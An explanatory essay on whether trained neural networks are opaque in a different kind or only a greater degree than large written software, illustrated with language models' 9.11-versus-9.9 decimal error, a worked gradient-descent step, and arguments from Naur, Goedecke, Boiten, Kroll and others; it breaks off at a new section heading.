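# Authorship, modularity and locality: how trained neural networks differ from written software

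## What does an engineer see in source code, and what in trained weights?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers, whereas a programmer writes the instructions in conventional software. The best-known networks today are language models, which predict how a text continues and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers and philosophers often call neural networks opaque, or black boxes, because even the people who built one usually cannot explain why it gives a particular answer. Critics reply that nobody fully understands a large conventional program either. Their position, the degree claim, is that networks are opaque in the same way as large software, only more so. The opposing position, the kind claim, is that networks lack something software has, so the two would not be equally understandable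 even if they were the same size and people spent the same effort studying them.

A small example makes the dispute easier to follow. In 2024, several language models made a mistake about decimals that a beginner could also write into a program short enough to print in full.

### A function that compares decimals

```python
def larger(a, b):
    """Return the larger of two decimal numbers, given as text."""
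    a_whole, a_rest = a.split(".")
    b_whole, b_rest = b.split(".")
    if int(a_whole) != int(b_whole):
        return a if int(a_whole) > int(b_whole) else b
    return a if int(a_rest) > int(b_rest) else b
```

This is source code, the text of a program in a language (here Python) made for people to read and write. A function is a named piece of a program that takes inputs and returns a result. This one takes two numbers as text, splits each at the decimal point and compares the parts before the point. If those are equal, it compares the parts after the point as though they were whole numbers too. Given "9.11" and "9.9", it finds that both parts before the point are 9, compares 11 with 9, and returns "9.11".

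Anyone who knows Python can work that out without running the program. They can also see that the function is right whenever two positive numbers have the same number of digits after the point, so a programmer who tried it only on prices would never notice the fault. It stops with an error on "9", which has no point to split at. The names and the sentence in triple quotation marks also record what the programmer was trying to do. Version 9.11 of a piece of software normally comes after version 9.9, so the same instructions would be correct in a function that puts versions in order, and they are faulty here only because they don't fulfil the stated purpose. Programmers call such a statement a specification. It defines what a system or part is supposed to do, so that someone can judge it wrong.

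In a real program this function would sit in a module, a file or group of files that does one job, such as ranking the entries in a contest. Other modules would use it through its interface, the rules for how one part of a program may use another. Here the rules are that the function takes two decimals and returns the larger one, so a programmer can use it without reading its code. To check that the function does this, a programmer writes a test, a small piece of code that runs the function on a known case and compares the result with the right answer. This function passes a test on 9.25 and 9.13 but fails one on 9.11 and 9.9.

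### The same answer from a language model

The question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger became famous through a singing contest on the Chinese television show *Singer 2024*. According to the South China Morning Post's *Maths test stumps AI models*, Sun Nan beat Chanté Moore by 13.8 per cent of the online vote to 13.11, some viewers joked that 13.11 was the larger number, and one of them suggested asking an AI. Zhang (2024), in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, reported that eight of twelve popular models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered the 9.11 and 9.9 question incorrectly. According to TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024), ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi switched to the right answer once users added "in terms of numerical value".

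The software vendor 16x Eval reports that newer models generally get the decimal question right, though they may get it wrong when the numbers are version numbers. Performance on elementary number tasks in general remains uneven. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a wide set of these tasks. The model gave exactly the right answer 76.6% of the time on numbers of ordinary length and 40.2% of the time on longer ones.

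Suppose an engineer had gone looking for the mistake inside one of the models of 2024. Llama 3.1 8B is a convenient choice, because its maker, Meta, published its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine what the network computes (engineers also call them parameters). There are about eight billion of them, arranged in large tables. A corner of one table looks roughly like this, with digits invented for the purpose:

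```
 0.0131  -0.0427   0.0052   0.0219
-0.0088   0.0174  -0.0316   0.0003
 0.0245   0.0061   0.0109  -0.0192
```

The network's designers gave the table as a whole a name and a place in the calculation, but not its individual entries. An engineer can copy an entry, change it or multiply by it, which is all that running the model requires, without knowing whether it affects how the model handles 9.11.

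An engineer can examine a network's activations as well as its weights. When a question arrives, the software first cuts the text into tokens, the chunks of characters that the network works on. In Ni's example, "9.11" becomes three tokens: 9, the point, and 11. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and combines these lists with the weights, layer after layer, until it has a score for every possible next token. The activations are the numbers it produces along the way. They are computed anew for each question, while the weights stay the same, and researchers have learned things from them that no one had read off the weights. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) describes a simple classifier that identifies the larger of two numbers from a model's activations. The models were right only 50–70% of the time when asked in words to compare pairs such as 5.7 × 10²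 and 580. Their activations contained information about which number was larger, but it often did not determine the answer.

The function's error can be explained in one sentence, but the models' error has several explanations that do not quite agree. Ni blames tokenization, which leaves an 11 to compare with a 9. That would be the same mistake the function makes. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, examine the models' internal representations and find that they encode a number digit by digit rather than by its value. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the layout of the question determines whether the model makes the error. When asked about 9.8 and 9.11, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong every time in a question-and-answer layout and right every time in a plainer one.

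That last result comes from a single-author preprint and needs some discounting. Sandoval ran each layout a thousand times on a setting that makes the model's output repeatable, so each thousand runs amount to little more than one observation. Still, the same weights and the same digits led to opposite answers, which tokens alone cannot easily explain. Sandoval also tried four other pairs of decimals. The seven-line function above gets all five pairs wrong, while the model, in the layout that caused trouble, got two wrong and three right, including 8.7 against 8.12. So the network does not compute that function when it compares decimals, although the two give the same answer on the famous example.

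### One step of gradient descent

The weights come from gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all trainable weights slightly in the direction that reduces error on examples. A network with two weights can illustrate one step. Its output is w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, and both weights start at 0.5. The single training example has inputs 1 and 2 and a target output of 2.

```
output      0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2            = 1.5
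loss        ½ × (1.5 − 2)²               = 0.125
slope, w1   (1.5 − 2) × 1                = −0.5
slope, w2   (1.5 − 2) × 2                = −1.0
new w1      0.5 − 0.1 × (−0.5)           = 0.55
new w2      0.5 − 0.1 × (−1.0)           = 0.6
new output  0.55 × 1 + 0.6 × 2           = 1.75
```

The loss measures how wrong the output is; here it is half the squared error. Each weight's slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight grows, which equals the error times the input. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. The procedure multiplies each slope by a step size, 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight. The output moves from 1.5 to 1.75, and the loss falls to a quarter of its previous value.

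Both weights moved, the second twice as far because its input was twice as large. A person chose the example, the loss and the step size, and no one chose 0.55 or 0.6. If the step is repeated, the error halves each time and the weights settle towards 0.6 and 0.7, which give exactly 2. Had both weights started at 0, they would have settled towards 0.4 and 0.8, which also give exactly 2. An engineer who wants to know why the first weight is 0.6 and not 0.4 can recount where it started and what training did to it. That account is complete, and nobody's reason for preferring 0.6 appears in it. (A second example with suitably different inputs would settle the matter in this toy case.)

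Training a language model repeats this step on a much larger scale. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, describes what is probably the smallest complete example, a 200-line program that learns to invent first names from a list of 32,000. Its model has 4,192 weights, which start as small random numbers. At each step the program takes one name, measures how badly the model predicts each next letter (the loss), and adjusts the weights using a refinement of the rule above. After a thousand steps the average loss has fallen from about 3.3, the value for blind guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37.

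Developers can also resume training on a finished model, usually with a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. This is called fine-tuning, and it is a common way to correct a model's behaviour. A model's weights contain no line about decimals that an engineer could edit. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned a Llama model on elementary number tasks, which improved it on many of them but not all.

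### What people write for a network

People write much of a neural network. They wrote all 200 lines of Karpathy's program, which cut text into tokens, define the architecture (which tables of weights exist, how large they are and the order in which they are used), compute the loss and run the training loop. Someone also chose the list of names. An engineer can read this code as she can the faulty function, and much of it would stay substantially the same for a far larger model. Karpathy describes everything beyond those 200 lines as a matter of efficiency. The number of weights, however, grows from 4,192 here to hundreds of billions.

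Philosophers who write about machine learning make the same distinction. According to Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, the training procedure is so transparent that students in a first course often have to write parts of it themselves, but the trained model is not transparent. They grant that anyone with the file can inspect the weights, but only in a sense they consider trivial, since nobody can survey the weights and say what rule the model uses to get from input to output.

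Karpathy had drawn this contrast for programmers in the November 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. Software 1.0 is code that people write, and with each line the programmer picks out a particular program from all the possible ones. For Software 2.0, people state a goal, such as agreement with a set of examples, and supply a rough skeleton, the architecture. A search by gradient descent then fills in the rest. Karpathy was enthusiastic about such programs and expected them to take over wherever people can check a result more easily than they can say how to reach it. He also acknowledged that developers would end up with networks that work well although "it's very hard to tell how", and would sometimes have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't.

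Programmers usually run source code only after a compiler has translated it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. Karpathy's essay likens the training data and architecture to source code, and the finished weights to the binary. This bears directly on the dispute between the degree claim and the kind claim. If the comparison is right, it is unfair to compare the printed function with a table of weights, and the function should be compared with the training data instead. The way developers work gives Karpathy's comparison some support. He notes that when a network fails on rare cases, its developers add examples of those cases and train it again.

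But source code determines what the compiled program must do with nearly every input, and a set of training examples doesn't do this for a network. The two-weight network has only one training example, which requires an output of 2 for the inputs 1 and 2. The weights 0.6 and 0.7 satisfy it, and so do 0.4 and 0.8, but for the inputs 1 and 0 the first pair gives 0.6 and the second gives 0.4. Someone who had read all the training data still wouldn't know which of the two networks they had.

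### Opaque to whom, and when

"Opaque" has had several meanings so far, so it needs a definition. The usual one comes from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who worked on computer simulation in the sciences. In his 2009 wording, quoted in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019), a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that a person could cite to explain what the system does.

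On this definition, a system is opaque only relative to a particular person. The decimal function is opaque to someone who cannot read Python, until they learn. An engineer with the complete weights of Llama 3.1 8B may still find the model opaque, because the relevant elements may be patterns in the activations that, as Zednik points out, do not correspond neatly to single weights. Humphreys also has a stronger notion, essential opacity, for systems whose relevant elements a person cannot come to know, given limited time, money and computing power. Better methods of analysis can move that limit.

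The definition initially favours the degree claim because it requires knowledge of *all* the relevant elements. By that standard, any program too long for one person to read is opaque to every engineer who works on it. Defenders of the kind claim therefore cannot rely on opacity alone and need properties that source code has and weights lack. The usual candidates are authorship, modularity and locality. The seven-line function has all three, but that is little evidence that a program of several million lines does. Authorship means that someone chose each part of a system for a reason that could be stated. Modularity means that a system divides into parts that people can understand and test through their interfaces. Locality means that a behaviour has its cause in a small, findable place, and that an engineer can list the effects of a change there.

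## Is software already too large for anyone to understand, and does that settle the matter?

People who hold the degree claim doubt that a program of several million lines still has these three properties in any useful sense. A 2023 exchange on the letters page of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* contains the usual form of this doubt and the usual answer. The computer scientist Matt Welsh had written in the January issue that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work." W. B. Langdon objected that nobody understands existing large systems either. He argued that staff leave, so neither the team that wrote a system nor the team that now maintains it fully understands it, and that the largest systems exceed a billion lines of code. He added that people all over the world still use these systems every day, with economic benefit.

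Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. No person or team understands the whole of a large software system.
2. No person or team understands the whole of a large neural network.
3. People lack the same sort of knowledge in both cases, and simply lack more of it with the network.
4. Society uses large software anyway and gains from it.
5. So the opacity of networks is nothing new, and gives no reason by itself to treat them differently from software.

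Langdon states the points about software and takes the one about networks from Welsh. The conclusion also depends on a claim he doesn't state, that the missing knowledge is of the same sort in both cases.

Welsh disputed that claim. He agreed that modern systems are extremely complex, but said engineers can still inspect and understand their source code directly, by hand or with analysis tools, except in languages such as Malbolge that were designed to be unreadable. A large AI model is just a mass of numbers, and he compared reading it to figuring out how a brain works by looking at its connections under an electron microscope.

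### What engineers don't know about their own products

Langdon's starting point has good support from people who work on large products. The software engineer Sean Goedecke reports in *Nobody knows how large software products work* that at big technology companies only a handful of people, and sometimes nobody, can say whether a given type of user has access to a given feature or how many plans the company offers. He blames features that affect every other feature. Once a company lets large customers set policy controls, each later feature needs a policy control, and once it translates the product, each later feature needs translations. When someone asks whether a European business that runs the software on its own servers may use a particular feature, an engineer has to investigate. The product changes faster than people can document it.

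Goedecke also writes that many behaviours of such a product have little or no conscious intent behind them. They result from interactions between default choices, so the people who document them are discovering how the system works for the first time. This is one engineer's testimony, without figures on how often it happens, but it counts against the idea that every behaviour of a program is there because somebody wanted it.

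The complaint that software is too large to understand is much older than today's networks. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), a master's thesis at MIT, argued that society already depended on systems it could not understand. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later became a critic of computing, supervised the thesis. Rosenberg treated incomprehensibility as relative to a person, as Humphreys later did with opacity. For example, an airline reservation system may be clear to the clerk who uses it daily and baffling to the analyst who has to modify it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, finds that in debates about AI it is still not always clear whether "opacity" refers to the system or to the situation of the people who face it.

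Rosenberg went further than Goedecke on authorship. She wrote that some systems had evolved into their present form and that nobody could be called their author, which left it unclear who was responsible for what they did. Widespread use did not reassure her, because people who cannot follow how a system works must either do its work themselves or accept its output uncritically, and so pass from relying on it to trusting it without justification. Langdon starts from much the same observation but finds it reassuring.

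In a passage of *No Silver Bullet* quoted in *Growing Software*, Frederick Brooks, who wrote about managing large software projects, argues that programs have become too complicated for people to specify in advance or build without faults. He says developers should therefore look to living things, above all the brain, whose secret is that it is "grown, not built". This is awkward for the claim that networks differ in kind from software, because its defenders now use nearly the same words to describe the difference. But according to *Growing Software*, Brooks still had deliberate engineering in mind, with developers adding to a working program in small steps as they come to understand the problem better. Someone still writes each addition. Brooks never proposed making software the way a farmer breeds the woolliest sheep, by influencing a process the farmer barely understands.

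Kroll's *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) also treats learned systems like other software, but more hopefully, arguing that people can understand both. An organisation that uses a system has chosen it for some purpose and must have had reasons to think it suitable. Others can examine those reasons, including the requirements, the alternatives the designers rejected and the tests they ran. They can also study the system from outside. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

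Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally difficult to understand, but argues that a company which deploys one without establishing what it is fit for has committed malpractice and should not blame the technology. This is a strong argument about responsibility, but it doesn't show that a network's mechanism is opaque in the same way as a program's, because Kroll thinks the mechanism is the wrong thing to concentrate on. The argument also works best for a system with one stated purpose, such as estimating the risk of rearrest. An auditor has much less to test a chatbot against when people consult it about tax, cooking and decimals.

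### The case for a difference in kind

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that AIs are code running on computers. But in *Grown, Not Crafted*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AIs violate many assumptions people make about handcrafted software. Their reasons, and those of others who think trained networks differ in kind from written software, concern authorship, modularity and locality.

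Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives authorship as his first reason. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he writes that when a video game character speaks a line, or a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, a human specifically programmed it to. (Interpretability is research into what the numbers inside a network do.) Nobody programmed in a language model's choice of one word over another. Its developers set the conditions, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but the exact structure that results is hard to predict or explain. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same contrast with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the same supplement, they assert that Deep Blue's engineers could have stated the entire meaning of every number in it, since they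 would not have put in a part whose function they didn't know.

If Goedecke is right that many behaviours of large products arise without anyone intending them, Amodei's contrast, taken literally, is too strong for those products. A narrower version still holds, because someone had a reason for choosing each default setting in Goedecke's products, even if nobody foresaw what the defaults would do together, while nobody had a reason for the weight of 0.6 in the two-weight network.

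The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, likes the gardening comparison but thinks it leaves out what people don't know. Engineers understand the training, but they often don't know why a language model becomes able to do things besides predicting words, or how its weights do them. Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers that people train to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes, and that turns out to be able to drive. They could list the position of every cog without knowing which ones control the steering.

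Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, makes the fullest case about modularity in an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing. Boiten spent twenty years on formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to show that a program meets its specification. These methods depend on compositionality, a form of modularity in which what the parts do and how they fit together are enough to explain the whole. Teams can then build and check parts separately and reuse them. Boiten argues that a neural network's structure has no meaningful relation to its functions. A precise formula gives the behaviour of each artificial neuron, but neither those formulas nor the wiring helps much in explaining what the whole network does. Engineers can therefore test only the whole network, and because every computation uses all of it, they cannot tell what proportion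 a set of tests has exercised.

Boiten admits that ordinary software also has properties that depend on the program as a whole, such as security and the use of memory or processing time, and that formal methods have had less success with them. Kroll points out that engineers can make any system reproducible if they choose to, even one that uses random numbers, as Sandoval did with the decimal question. This weakens another difference on Boiten's list, which is that many networks may answer the same input differently on different occasions, so a correct answer proves only that a correct answer is possible.

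On locality, Boiten complains that retraining a network to correct a fault does not confine the change to that fault, which he thinks also rules out regression testing. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with 9.11 and 9.9. The research lab Transluce examined a version of Llama 3.1 8B as it wrongly called 9.11 the larger number, and found strong activations associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky started applauding at the demonstration, but observed that the repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. That is true of the function printed earlier, where deleting `int` twice from the last line fixes the mistake for positive numbers, because Python then compares the digits from left to right.

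### Knowing every part and being able to look one up

Even if Langdon is right that no engineer or team knows what every part of a large program does, for each part there may still be some engineer who could find out. Welsh's reply depends on this distinction. The evidence for the degree claim mostly supports only the point that no one knows every part.

Goedecke's account supports both statements. He says that the only reliable way to answer many questions about a product is to look at the codebase, and that engineers who do so get answers. If a stable team looks after that part of the code, one of its members often knows the answer already. The computer scientist Peter Naur thought programming consisted of this kind of knowledge. If a reorganisation has broken up the team, an engineer investigates by trying out the product, reading the code, or performing what Goedecke calls "exploratory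 surgery", such as forcing a check always to succeed and watching what changes. The company then has an answer, though it may go out of date at the next release.

Researchers have had less success explaining why language models say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, though the question is equally simple. Transluce's demonstration adds dates and Bible verses to the earlier findings about tokens, digits and the layout of the question. These findings may all be parts of one explanation, but nobody has put them together so that an engineer could check the result the way she can check the function.

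Still, Welsh's reply needs some repair, because ease of inspection cannot be the difference. As Duede and Davey granted, anyone with the file can inspect a network's weights. According to Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the weights lack an interpretation in terms of the subject the network deals with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds and getting a lecture on quantum fields. The lecture might be correct in every detail, but it wouldn't explain the gears. Source code usually describes a program at something like the level of the gears.

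Understanding every part of a program also doesn't guarantee understanding the whole. The philosopher Kathleen Creel observes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a person can in principle trace any program step by step, but that doing so doesn't always reveal how the steps interact or how much each contributed to the result. Tracing a long program could take more than a lifetime, even without counting the possible paths through it. There is also a mathematical limit, since no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

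An error can also go unnoticed for years in code that anyone can read. Creel's example is a pair of standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, written in different programming languages. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same quantity with both, and differences between the results exposed coding errors that cosmologists hadn't known about. They found the errors by comparing outputs, as an auditor might with two networks, but they could then trace the differences to mistakes in the code and correct them.

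### Equal size and equal effort

In a fair comparison, equally capable people would have the same time and money to study either a program or a network of the same size. If both groups could then answer the same sorts of question, the difference people notice today would be one of degree. It would be a difference in kind if the people studying the network still did worse, and continued to do so at other sizes and with more effort.

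Creel draws nearly this distinction. She writes that a large climate or cosmology simulation is opaque by accident, because it is big and people have kept adding to it, so a similar but smaller program would be easier to understand. In a deep neural network there are very many tiny, simple units, and a map of how they connect would not explain why the network classified an image correctly. But small networks are also easier to understand. The perceptron of the 1950s adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, and mathematicians can prove what it can learn. So defenders of the kind claim need to show more than that small programs are clear.

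It is also difficult to compare the sizes of programs and neural networks. Karpathy's name generator has 4,192 weights, which take up about 17 kilobytes at four bytes each. At 40 characters a line, a program of that size has roughly 400 lines, and one engineer could read it. The same conversion makes Llama 3.1 8B, at two bytes a weight, as large as a program of some 400 million lines. The conversion is crude because a character of code and a byte of a weight serve different functions. But it suggests that the model is no larger than the biggest systems Langdon had in mind, so size alone is unlikely to explain the contrast Welsh drew between software and neural networks.

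Software may be better understood partly because people have put more effort into understanding it. Programmers have had decades to develop debuggers, tests and tools for analysing code. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people, and 0.01% as much money, as work on making AI more capable. Amodei would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability will be able to diagnose problems reliably even in very advanced models. His essay reports some progress already, including the discovery of more than 30 million features (patterns in activations that researchers match to concepts) in one commercial model. One can therefore agree with Amodei that networks differ fundamentally from traditional software today and still expect much of the practical difference to disappear.

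Anyone comparing software with networks must also decide which effort to count. Much of the work of explaining a program happens while people write it, when they choose names, divide the code into functions and record what each one is for. Later readers benefit from that work. If it counts as effort spent on understanding, networks have received far less effort than software, and the comparison is unfair to them. It seems better to count only the work people do once the system exists, because defenders of the kind claim say that built-in explanations are one of the things that set software apart. Welsh's exception for Malbolge suggests that code can lack this advantage and still be code.

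The two-weight network shows that a network can differ in kind from written software and still be easy to understand. It lacks authorship because nobody had a reason for choosing 0.6, and it is too small for size or effort to explain that lack. Yet a reader can understand it completely in a minute. Anyone defending the claim that networks differ in kind therefore has to show both that a property is missing and that its absence makes some question harder to answer as networks grow.

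### Opaque at one level and clear at another

Some opacity has nothing to do with a system's size or with whether it is a program or a network. In a 2016 paper on machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated opacity due to secrecy, opacity due to a lack of technical skill, and opacity due to the way learning algorithms work. For both programs and networks, publishing the code or weights removes the first type, and teaching people the skills removes the second. Burrell describes the third, in a passage that Creel quotes, as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Only the third type could support the claim that networks differ in kind from written software.

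Creel then separates three things that an expert might know about a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. None of them guarantees another. For example, balloon-borne telescopes need special circuits because cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics. Someone could understand the algorithm and the code perfectly and still not know that a ray had corrupted last night's data.

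| Level | Large climate simulation | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Written down for many parts, but obscured by local fixes that have no theoretical motive | Known for the training procedure, unknown for the rules that training produced |
| Code structure | Divided into named parts, though too large and interconnected to map with ease | Every connection is known, but a map of them does not explain the result |
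| Single run | Engineers can trace it afterwards with the help of logs | Engineers can record every activation |

A single run of the network is easy to inspect. Anyone with the weights and the input can repeat the calculation and see every intermediate number, whereas most companies can't do the same for a transaction that went wrong last month across several machines. The network is hardest to understand at the level of the algorithm, where the climate simulation is also hard to understand. Modellers patch such programs with kludges, bits of code that make the model run but correspond to nothing in the theory, and Creel thinks these may change which algorithm the program follows. Her other case of functional opacity is genetic programming, in which a computer produces programs by randomly mutating and recombining earlier ones and keeping those that perform best. The result is ordinary code,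 but people may still be unable to say what algorithm it implements.

So the division between clear and opaque systems does not match the division between code and weights. A stronger version of the claim that programs and networks differ in kind would say that people normally write down a program's algorithm before or while they write the program, whereas somebody has to discover a trained network's algorithm afterwards. The kludged simulation is then a program whose written account is partly out of date.

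### What depends on the answer

Most people who depend on software never read it, and those who trust it do so because others have checked it. Kroll describes the methods: written requirements, design reviews, tests, audits after release and, for aircraft or medical devices, assurance cases, which are documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. If networks are opaque in the same way as software, only more so, engineers might be able to check them with the same methods and more labour. Rosenberg's worry that people often trust software more than the checks justify would still apply to networks.

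If networks differ from written software in kind, some of these methods lose their basis. An assurance case for a large program can use separate evidence about its parts. Boiten thinks a network can be tested only as a whole, and that these tests will never cover more than "a drop in the ocean" of possible inputs. He concludes that professionals have a duty to keep current AI systems out of serious applications, though he would accept them as components where something else reliably catches their mistakes. Kroll also opposes careless use, which he calls malpractice, and he acknowledged in 2018 that nobody had settled how to test learned models by examining their internals. The two disagree mainly about how much confidence people can gain by studying a system's purpose, inputs and results from the outside.

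Checking each output independently can substitute for understanding the system, whichever claim is right. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic quantity called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and three of the measurements mattered most. These helped the mathematicians form a conjecture that they could then try to prove by ordinary mathematics, so the network's opacity did not weaken the result. A bank that uses a network to assess mortgage applications has no comparable way to check each decision when it makes it. It learns only years later whether a borrower repays, and Amodei notes that the law may require it to explain its decision long before then.

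## What does it add that a person wrote each line?

Because a person wrote each line of a program, an engineer has somewhere to look for the reason a particular line is there. The engineer also has a standard of error, since when the program misbehaves, they can compare the line with what somebody wanted and find it wrong. These two benefits are easily confused, but it helps to consider them separately because the reasons for a program's lines can be lost while the standard of error remains.

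The word `int` in the last line of the decimal function has both. It converts "11" and "9" into whole numbers before comparing them. An engineer who wonders why it is there can start with the function's name and its one-sentence description. A comment might explain the conversion. Most teams also keep a change history, which records who changed which lines and when, usually with a short explanation. If none of these helps, she can ask the programmer, who may remember copying the line from a program that sorts software versions. Any of these sources may be missing or misleading, but somebody put `int` there for a reason, even if it was a bad one.

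### When is a line of code wrong?

The decimal function is faulty only because of what it is meant to do, since the same code would put software versions in order correctly. If someone renamed it `f` and deleted its description, a reader could still work out what it returns for any two inputs, but could not say whether it has a bug. (The rest of the program would usually settle the question, since whatever calls `f` would pass it either vote shares or version numbers, probably with names attached.)

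A bug is therefore a departure from what someone meant, and this can happen at several levels. If a programmer types `<` instead of `>`, the line doesn't do what he meant it to do. With `int`, the line does what he meant, but he was wrong about how decimals work, so the function fails to return the larger number. A function can also match its description when the description itself is wrong, say because the contest's organisers wanted it to report ties. Engineers then blame the specification. Even a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification can't show that the specification is right.

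Programmers have intentions for code at all these levels, down to single words, which is why an engineer can say which line is wrong as well as that the program is wrong. But the intentions that determine what counts as a bug need not be the original programmer's, so a program can still have bugs long after everyone who wrote it has left. If a company moves a correct version-sorting function into its vote-counting program, the function now has a bug even though its code is unchanged, because the people who now decide what the program is for have changed the standard.

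### A compiler and two teams

The reasons are more fragile if Peter Naur was right that programmers hold them mainly in their heads. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program's text and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity, in this sense, can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

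A programmer with such a theory can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, why that part is the way it is, and how best to change the program to meet a new demand. Naur thought no document could contain all of this. The programmer has to notice that the new demand resembles something the program already does, and people can't write down rules for noticing such resemblances, just as they can't for recognising faces or tunes.

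His main evidence is a story about a compiler. A team he calls group A had written one for a programming language, L, and it worked very well. Group B had to write a compiler for a slightly larger language, L + M, on a different computer. B decided to start from A's compiler, under a contract that gave it the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and A's personal advice. B then sent A its plans for adding M. In several major cases, B proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, instead of using facilities that A had built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in the documentation. A's members saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

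With that help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in B's organisation later took it over without help from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions of many kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

The story is persuasive about how hard it is to take over a design, but less persuasive about what documents can contain. A's documentation described the facilities that B overlooked, so at least part of the theory was on paper and B had failed to absorb it. More time might have fixed that. Naur's other case, a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories, also suggests that time matters a great deal. The programmers who installed the system and traced its faults had worked on it full time for years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on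 the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help them. Programmers at individual sites, who had the documentation and full guidance on using the system, regularly ran into problems that the first team solved easily. Nobody in either case compared equally experienced people with and without access to the authors.

Naur held that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He thought it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from the documentation alone, though he allowed that a team might attempt a revival at great cost and end up with a theory that differs from the original. He advised new teams to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

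### Reviving an abandoned program

Goedecke, in *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, says Naur is "dead wrong" about this. Large systems with users contain thousands of odd cases that even a team familiar with the system couldn't reproduce from scratch. Successful rewrites begin by separating and replacing a small piece of the old system, so engineers have to be able to change the old system before they can replace it. Engineers also revive abandoned programs all the time. At a company with hundreds of millions of lines of code, a few resignations at the wrong moment, or a year without maintenance, can leave a program with nobody who knows it. Goedecke has taken over such programs himself. He follows one path through the code from beginning to end, then slowly branches out, making careful changes along the way.

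This is one engineer's experience, but a few real revivals are enough to refute a claim of strict impossibility. It is less clear whether they refute what Naur cared about most. Goedecke claims only that he built a theory good enough to work with, not that he recovered the original programmers' theory, and he thinks that everyone working on a large enough system has a partly wrong one. He could also change the program and see what happened, so he didn't have to rely on documentation alone. Program size may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Goedecke points out that GCC, a widely used compiler, grew from about 100,000 lines in 1987 to over fourteen million in 2015, so the advice to start again may have been sound for the programs Naur knew.

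A new team may fail to recover the code's history. For example, a billing program might round amounts down for customers in one country and to the nearest cent everywhere else. An engineer can find the line responsible and work out what it does, but she may still not know whether a law requires it, the company once promised it to a large customer, or somebody made a mistake. Goedecke likes a reader's suggestion that a theory of a codebase might be partly about time, and include knowing why the team built something when it did. The code often doesn't record those reasons, and a careful engineer who can't find them out will probably leave the rounding alone.

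If Naur is right, much of the software in use has in practice lost its authorship, because someone once had a reason for every line but nobody can now state it. If Goedecke is right, engineers can learn much of what the author would have told them from the program's names, its divisions and its resemblance to other programs they have seen. Access to the author then matters less than these clues in the text, and perhaps something other than a person, such as an AI system that writes code, could leave equally useful ones. I think each has the better evidence on a different question, Goedecke on recovering what a program does and Naur on losing the reasons it was written that way.

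The question of whether someone intended the rounding rule has an answer, even if nobody can find it. We already know that nobody intended any individual weight in a network.

### Did Deep Blue's builders know what every number meant?

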